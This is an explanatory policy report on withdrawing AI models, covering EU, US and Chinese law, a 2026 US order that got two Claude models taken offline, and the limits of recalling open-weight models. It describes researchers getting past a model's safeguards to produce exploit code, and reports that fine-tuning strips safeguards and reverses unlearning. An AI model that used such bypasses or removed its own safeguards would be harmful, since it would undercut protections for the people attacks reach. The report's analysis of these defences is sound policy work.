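A high-risk system loses its exemption after "significant changes" in its design. The original Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, equates these with "substantial modification", a term the Act uses for new systems. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the rules or changes its intended purpose.

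CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the test to a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool each year on recent applications, lowers the score an applicant needs, or uses the tool for more kinds of job. The answer is also unclear when the vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer, much more accurate one.

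Updating one AI system can also affect others. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide when to alert nurses afterwards. If the provider of the first system recalibrates it, the second may start missing patients in trouble, even though nobody has changed the second system.

These tests compare a modified system with the version that was originally assessed. Many exempt systems will never have been assessed under the Act, so officials may have no record to compare them with. A provider could dispute how much its hiring tool has changed since 2027, just as American utilities argued for decades about what counted as routine maintenance.

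### Is the exemption a loophole?

According to HumanXAI, critics object that the exemption gives companies a reason to release systems before December 2027, especially those that would be most expensive to bring into compliance. A hiring tool released before then could stay exempt indefinitely.

The Act's preamble bases the exemption on the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who already use the systems. These are good reasons to give companies a few more years, but not to exempt a private employer's hiring tool permanently when a public authority's has to comply by 2030.

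A better argument for the exemption is that other laws still apply to exempt systems. An employer that uses an exempt tool must obey EU rules on discrimination and data protection, and regulators have used these rules against existing AI products. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The company restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks.

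Many exemptions may also end sooner than the critics fear. A hiring tool often relies on a hosted language model from another company, which may retire that model within a year or two. The tool's provider would then have to switch models, and the exemption would end if regulators treated the switch as a significant change. The exemption will probably last longest for simpler systems that companies run on their own computers, such as a credit-scoring formula.

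### What applies to existing systems immediately

The AI Act's bans on certain practices apply to AI systems regardless of when they were released. The first bans took effect in February 2025. They cover, for example, AI that manipulates people into seriously harming themselves, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment.

The EU added two more bans in 2026, after "nudification" apps spread. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The European Parliament announced in May that companies had until that date to make their systems comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

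The new bans cover any system that a provider designed to make such material. They also cover a system designed for other purposes if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get it to make such material without much technical work, and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Precautions can include removing images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. A person who uses AI to make such material breaks the law even if the provider's precautions were adequate.

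A provider can add a filter to a hosted image generator for all users at once, but not to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The European Union acknowledged this in the amendment's preamble. When someone gets around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether the release was open-source. For example, the provider of an open-weight model might have to publish a safer version.

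Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin, and this duty also covers existing systems. It has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and providers of older ones had four months to comply. The Commission had proposed a longer grace period, until February 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the delay did not cover other transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes.

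The EU's AI Office enforces these rules for many systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The amended Act, published in July, allows the office to inspect a company, order it to comply and have a system withdrawn or recalled. If a company ignores an order, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers are of little use against an exempt high-risk system, however, because its provider has no high-risk duties to breach.

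### Old general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, get only a temporary exemption. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The most capable models also need risk assessments by then.

Some of this is difficult to do afterwards. For example, a company that did not keep a list of the websites it used in 2022 may be unable to reconstruct it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not require providers to retrain old models, or to make them unlearn data, if the work is impossible or if information about the training data is unavailable or too burdensome to recover, but the provider must disclose and justify the gap. A model trained on data that the provider cannot account for may therefore stay on the market.

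Before the guidelines came out, lawyers were already trying to work out how the law applies when someone modifies an old model. For example, a retailer might take a language model from 2024, fine-tune it to answer customers' questions and release the result in September 2025. The original provider has until August 2027 to comply, but the modified version is new. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) called it farcical to regulate a minor change to a model that was itself still exempt. The retailer could not properly describe the model's structure if the original provider had not yet documented it. The firm wanted every modified version of an exempt model to be exempt too.

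That would have protected small businesses, but also companies that retrained an old model heavily enough to make it much more capable. The Commission instead set a compute threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵, which almost no retailer would come close to.

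The guidelines treat everything a developer does to its own model after the first large training run, including further training, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that released a model in June 2025 could therefore keep improving it and arguably still have until 2027 to comply. This delay ends on a fixed date, so it matters less than the exemption for hiring tools.

### US laws and proposals

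California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new covered model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but not for a model it leaves unchanged. Other duties apply to models already in use, including reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not authorise officials to withdraw a model.

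New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

An executive order, such as the one President Trump issued on June 2, 2026, can direct federal agencies to use the powers Congress has given them but cannot create new ones. The government used existing powers that month to have two Claude models withdrawn. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under it to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might find a problem in a deployed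 model, but the accord gives no agency the legal power to remove it.

Congress could create such a power. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme, and fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without taking part. The bill defines deployment to include giving people access to a system, so it could apply to a model that a company released earlier and still hosts.

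Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power in a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. The draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

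Requiring proof in court protects a company, and everyone who relies on its model, from an official's mistake or grudge. But the word "imminent" could make the power hard to use in time. If tests showed that a deployed model could help an amateur attack a hospital network, but nobody had yet tried, a judge might well find that the danger was neither imminent nor catastrophic. The government could return to court when an attack looked likely, and the provider of a hosted model could shut it down within hours, but by then it would be too late to withdraw an open-weight model.

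The federal government could also try to restrict AI models under older statutes, but this is legally risky, as the failed bump stock ban showed. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

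### China's filing system

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Under measures that took effect on August 15, 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures do not exempt services already running. About two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese app store.

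Providers still have duties after they file. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, retrain or adjust the model, and report the problem. Officials can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. The government does not first have to prove to a court that a catastrophe is close.

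These powers suit hosted models, because officials can identify the company that runs the service. They are much less useful against open-weight models, even though Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. The measures do not cover people who develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

### Are model weights speech?

An American developer could also challenge restrictions on its weights under the First Amendment. The *Bernstein* litigation over encryption did not settle whether the First Amendment protects source code, and model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is.

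The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that model weights do not deserve the protection that source code received. Programmers read each other's source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads billions of weights for the ideas in them. Weights are mainly used to instruct a machine.

Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models themselves have a claim to be "pure speech" because developers train them on human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. According to the article, governments can still regulate AI systems, but lawmakers should be precise about which part they are regulating.

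Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. A chatbot can tell its user that Paul was the best Beatle even if everyone at the company that made it disagrees, so it is hard to see its output as a message from any human. But the article does not claim that weights and outputs have no First Amendment protection.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about most uses of weights. A company that downloads a model to sort invoices is not receiving anyone's ideas. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publishing the weights helps other scientists check results. A court could protect sharing weights for research and still let the government restrict a dangerous model, as the appeals court in *Junger* suggested for encryption code.

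The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025 suggests that a developer could lose in court even if the First Amendment applies. Congress had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it banned in the United States, where about 170 million people used it. The Court assumed that the law affected free speech but upheld it unanimously, because the government was concerned about China's access to users' data rather than what people said on the app. A law against dangerous AI capabilities might pass the same test if it did not depend on the opinions a model expresses.

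Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes a way to regulate before courts decide whether model weights are speech. Vagle thinks the answer is unclear, but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. A law designed this way would be more likely to survive if judges later decided that weights are speech.

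The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court said that such a board must decide quickly. To ban a film, the board must go to court and prove its case, and the court must also rule promptly. A law on model weights could copy this by giving officials, say, 30 days to test a model and requiring them to sue to stop its release. It would also need clear standards, so that officials could not refuse a licence because they disliked the developer.

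These protections would slow the government somewhat, but delay is less of a problem before release, because the developer would still hold the only copies during the 30 days. Once the weights are public, the government has to defend a restriction that may no longer prevent much harm.

This problem arose in the United States in 1979, when a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, accepting that publication could cause grave harm. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

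## What happened when the US government had two Claude models withdrawn?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for everyone the same night. It could do this because it hosted the models and controlled access to them. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's safeguards and promised to work more closely with officials.

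### The timeline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous.

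The main dates come from Anthropic's posts and from letters that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | Anthropic receives the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and disables both models for all users |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
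| June 18 | Four members of Congress, from both parties, question the order's legal and factual basis |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| June 26 | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented Legion. In 2024 the same department gave Kaspersky's American customers about three months to replace their antivirus software.

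Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because officials could approve a list of named institutions for it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

### How an order about foreigners affected everyone

In his June 12 letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

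Under US export rules, a foreign person is generally anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered both a user in Paris and a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking internet connections from abroad would not have identified foreigners inside the United States. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so Anthropic may not know who they are. Because each mistake could have broken the law, Anthropic disabled both models for Americans too, although the order did not require a licence to serve Americans. Its other models stayed online.

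A provider that already knew its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to collect identity documents from everyone in advance, which many people would find intrusive. When Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26, he avoided this problem by listing approved institutions. He allowed foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026).

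### Was using the models an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

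An "is informed" letter takes effect without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed this letter. He said the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation on exports that could help military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, and Lutnick did not say what military intelligence use he feared. The other provision allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether officials had followed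 the interagency and public notice process that the same law requires.

Even if the department could control the models, using them probably doesn't count as an export. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. A person who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not the weights or the source code.

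The department's earlier statements make its position harder to defend. In 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently thought that existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

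The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a hosted model's answers. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States, which does not count as a deemed export even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code. Slowly copying a model through its answers should arguably be treated the same way.

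Rozenshtein suggests that the government would have a better argument if it claimed that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model gave a foreign user the information needed to build a restricted hacking tool, that answer could be an export. But this would justify controlling only certain answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

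No court has ruled on these legal questions. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Legion, which makes legal software, sued the US government, arguing that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

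Like the bump stock ban, the order relied on a statute that did not clearly cover it. But the government lifted this order before a judge could rule, so the government can try the same legal theory again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### How serious was the flaw?

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the government, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role, but said the decision was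 based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. He said that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused because it prioritized keeping the product on sale over safety, and the government issued the order as a last resort.

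Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on this evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of leading models.

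Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Because attackers could download Kimi, the order did not take this ability away from them.

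Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts agreed with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. Stamos organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They also warned that the order would take a useful tool away from defenders.

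These findings show that the reported flaw gave attackers little they did not already have, but a worse flaw could still be harmful. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. The company expects that someone will eventually find a method that broadly defeats such safeguards, although no tester had done so by the end of June. The government may have had good reason to worry about the safeguards but chosen a weak example.

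The flaw also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. Semafor reported a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a partner too closely linked to China. The partner was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic. OpenAI received a request before release, rather than an order after it as Anthropic did, and released the model on June 26 to about 20 approved customers.

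### What ended the dispute

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei, who had clashed with the administration, took a hands-off role, and people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this had reduced friction.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement left users with a slightly less useful product. According to Anthropic, government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes their view of the old safeguards accurately, the case for withdrawing the model is weaker.

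In his letter of June 30, Lutnick listed three promises from Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable new models for testing before release, and provide computing power for government research.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and did not offer the company notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers got no protection either.

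Part of the problem was that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards is. Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a flaw takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the flaw Amazon reported would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

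A scale like this would be more useful if the government also had milder remedies to match the lower scores. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it lacks them and so relies on emergency export controls and private pressure. With a milder remedy, officials could have required the new classifier by a deadline and left Fable 5 online in the meantime. That would have been reasonable if they accepted Anthropic's evidence, but too slow if they believed attackers could already use the model as a weapon.

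### What the withdrawal cost users

The best measurement of the effect on users comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Hua compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. The data were public pull requests (proposed changes to a software project's code). Hua could identify the model only when a pull request's description named it, which was the case for only about 1% of the merged requests made with Anthropic's coding tool.

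The programmers switched to Opus 4.8 almost at once. Before the withdrawal, 82.3% of the requests they made with Claude named Fable 5. During it, 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Hua also checked what share of requests were merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than when it was not, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The programmers did not slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 afterwards.

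After Fable 5 came back, they named it in only 26.9% of their requests. Some programmers may have found Opus 4.8 good enough. The extra blocked requests or the price may have put others off, since Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 and charged separately for it after July 7.

Hua's study probably understates what some users lost. More than 90% of the programmers' requests were already being merged before Fable 5 existed, so a better model could not raise the rate much. In a sample of 2,019 requests, programmers had merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the programmer was satisfied. The study does not measure time saved or cover the security work that partners had wanted Mythos 5 for. The programmers could also easily switch to Opus 4.8, which was available in the same tool.

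The evidence of greater harm is anecdotal. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Legion told the court that Fable 5 was integral to building and running its platform. Customers often had no claim to compensation. Their contracts typically gave them credits for short outages and let them leave after very long ones, and Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day outage fell between the two.

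The withdrawal would probably have cost much more if the model had been older. A business that adopted Fable 5 on June 10 could return on June 13 to whatever it had used the week before. A business that had spent a year testing a model and designing products around it would have much more to redo. Suppose 1,000 businesses a month start relying on a model, and replacing it at short notice would cost each of them $20,000. Withdrawing the model would cost them $20 million after one month and $240 million after a year, if none had switched to another model by then. Shutting the model down would take a few hours of technical work in either case.

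### How rivals and other governments reacted

The day after the withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three announcements as responses to the American order.

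Sakana's slogan was clearly a response to the order. The case is weaker for Z.ai and Rio, because large models take a long time to train. At most, the order influenced when the two released their models and how they advertised them.

It is also unclear how many customers left American companies because of the order. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But their article appeared on July 1, so almost all of that growth must have happened before anyone could react to the order. Hua's figures can't answer the question either, because they show which Claude model programmers used but not how many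 switched to another company's models.

France's president responded publicly to the withdrawal by warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to have models withdrawn a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

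Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Few countries can afford to do the same with AI, because training a leading model costs so much. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guaranteed access to American models and keep open-weight models as a backup.

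An open-weight backup would be weaker than the models it replaced. In July, British and American government testers had Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. A country that had already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it, but would have to get newer models from somewhere else.

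## Can a model be withdrawn once its weights are public?

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in one evening because it controlled access to the model. Developers and websites have tried to withdraw models that people had already downloaded. They took down the best-known copies, but other copies stayed available each time. A government can still influence which companies host and use a published model, and whether its developer publishes the next one.

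### Four attempts to remove a model

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, a program that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a realistic fake nude. Vice reported on it on June 26, and the programmer withdrew it the next day, writing that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". GitHub, a site where programmers share code, deleted copies in July. But the program ran on users' computers, so everyone who had downloaded it still had the model. In 2020 Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes, found a bot on the messaging app Telegram that used a version of the software. By July 2020, people had publicly shared the bot's fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

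In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, which copies files directly between users' computers. Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, which removed some download tools and copies, but the BitTorrent copies had no central host to notify. Within weeks, university researchers released Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so running Vicuna also required the original weights, but many people still managed to run it. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

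The company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. It was trained on images from a huge collection of web links. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection included more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In August 2024 Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page without explaining why. Programs that fetched it from that page stopped working. Another account then posted a copy on the same site, labelled as a mirror of Runway's deleted page.

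Civitai is a website for sharing image models and small add-on files, including ones that make a general model draw a particular person. Researchers at Oxford counted nearly 35,000 such files for making deepfakes, mostly of women. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. Users had already begun saving the files, and in July 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

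These removals probably deterred some casual users, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Researchers and reporters can count the files on a public website or the images a bot's users share, but not the copies on private disks, so all of these figures probably understate how many copies are still in use.

### Why recall fails

Copies of a model are free to make and hard to trace. A hosting site can look for a forbidden file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. Many users compress models to run them on smaller computers, which produces a new file with a new fingerprint even when they aren't trying to hide anything.

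People also publish versions of open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these versions of advanced models, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Hundreds are versions of gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing. Withdrawing the original model would leave all of these versions online.

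A little further training can undo most safeguards because they change how a model responds without removing what it knows. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that research published in May 2026 showed this to be quick and easy. Some models barely need altering. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in tests by the British and American governments, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits.

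### Can safeguards survive alteration?

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that further training cannot easily undo. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. In 2025 Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training, which is very little. The knowledge had apparently remained in the model, but ordinary tests had not detected it.

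Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They filtered documents that could help someone make biological weapons out of the training data, and compared the resulting models with an unfiltered one. The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about those topics, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

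A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The experiment used small models, and a larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge itself. Filtering is probably better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well already has most of the skills it needs to find security flaws.

In late 2025, another team, including researchers working with Anthropic, trained a model so that knowledge of one subject collected in a separate part of its weights, which they could then delete. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. But the model had only 254 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

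Özcan and her co-authors report complaints that such methods either make models less useful or are too easy to get around, but they think it is far too early to dismiss the methods. Even a perfect method would help only with future models, because the developer has to apply it before publishing the weights, and people who prefer older models that lack it can keep using them.

### What can governments still reach?

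Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a company or product that many others depend on, so an order to a few companies affects everyone else.

The most obvious places to restrict a published model are hosting sites and cloud companies. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the technology policy scholar MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should ban any model that fails a safety assessment, including open-weight ones. He argues that people who wanted a banned model would have to find it on a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon or Google, and that US law can reach both. He thinks a ban would drive the model underground,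 where ordinary companies would not want to look for it.

MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies but too optimistic about everyone else. LLaMA spread without a hosting site, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a model without a cloud company. He compares his ban to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals ignore them, but a file is much easier to copy than a gun. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach foreign servers and users, and suggests cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers.

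His case is stronger for the largest models, which Webster says can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. If cloud companies obeyed a ban, most people who wanted to use these models would be left with a weaker model or a slower one. But the ban would do little about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which runs on a gaming computer.

Another weakness of export controls is that they mainly restrict foreigners, while a criminal at home can misuse the same weights. An article in Just Security predicts that such controls on open-source models would be "porous and ineffective". It recommends judging each model's risks to decide how its developer should release it, which has to be done before the weights are public.

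### What did the US do about Chinese models in 2026?

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the American debate in 2026 was mostly about foreign developers. The government's main threat was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies approved adding the firms in June, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing a company makes it harder for it to buy American chips and software, but does not in itself stop Americans from using a model it has already published.

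According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. It published them despite pressure from American officials during those eleven days. Parts of the administration had revived earlier efforts at de facto bans on foreign open models, according to an Axios report cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table".

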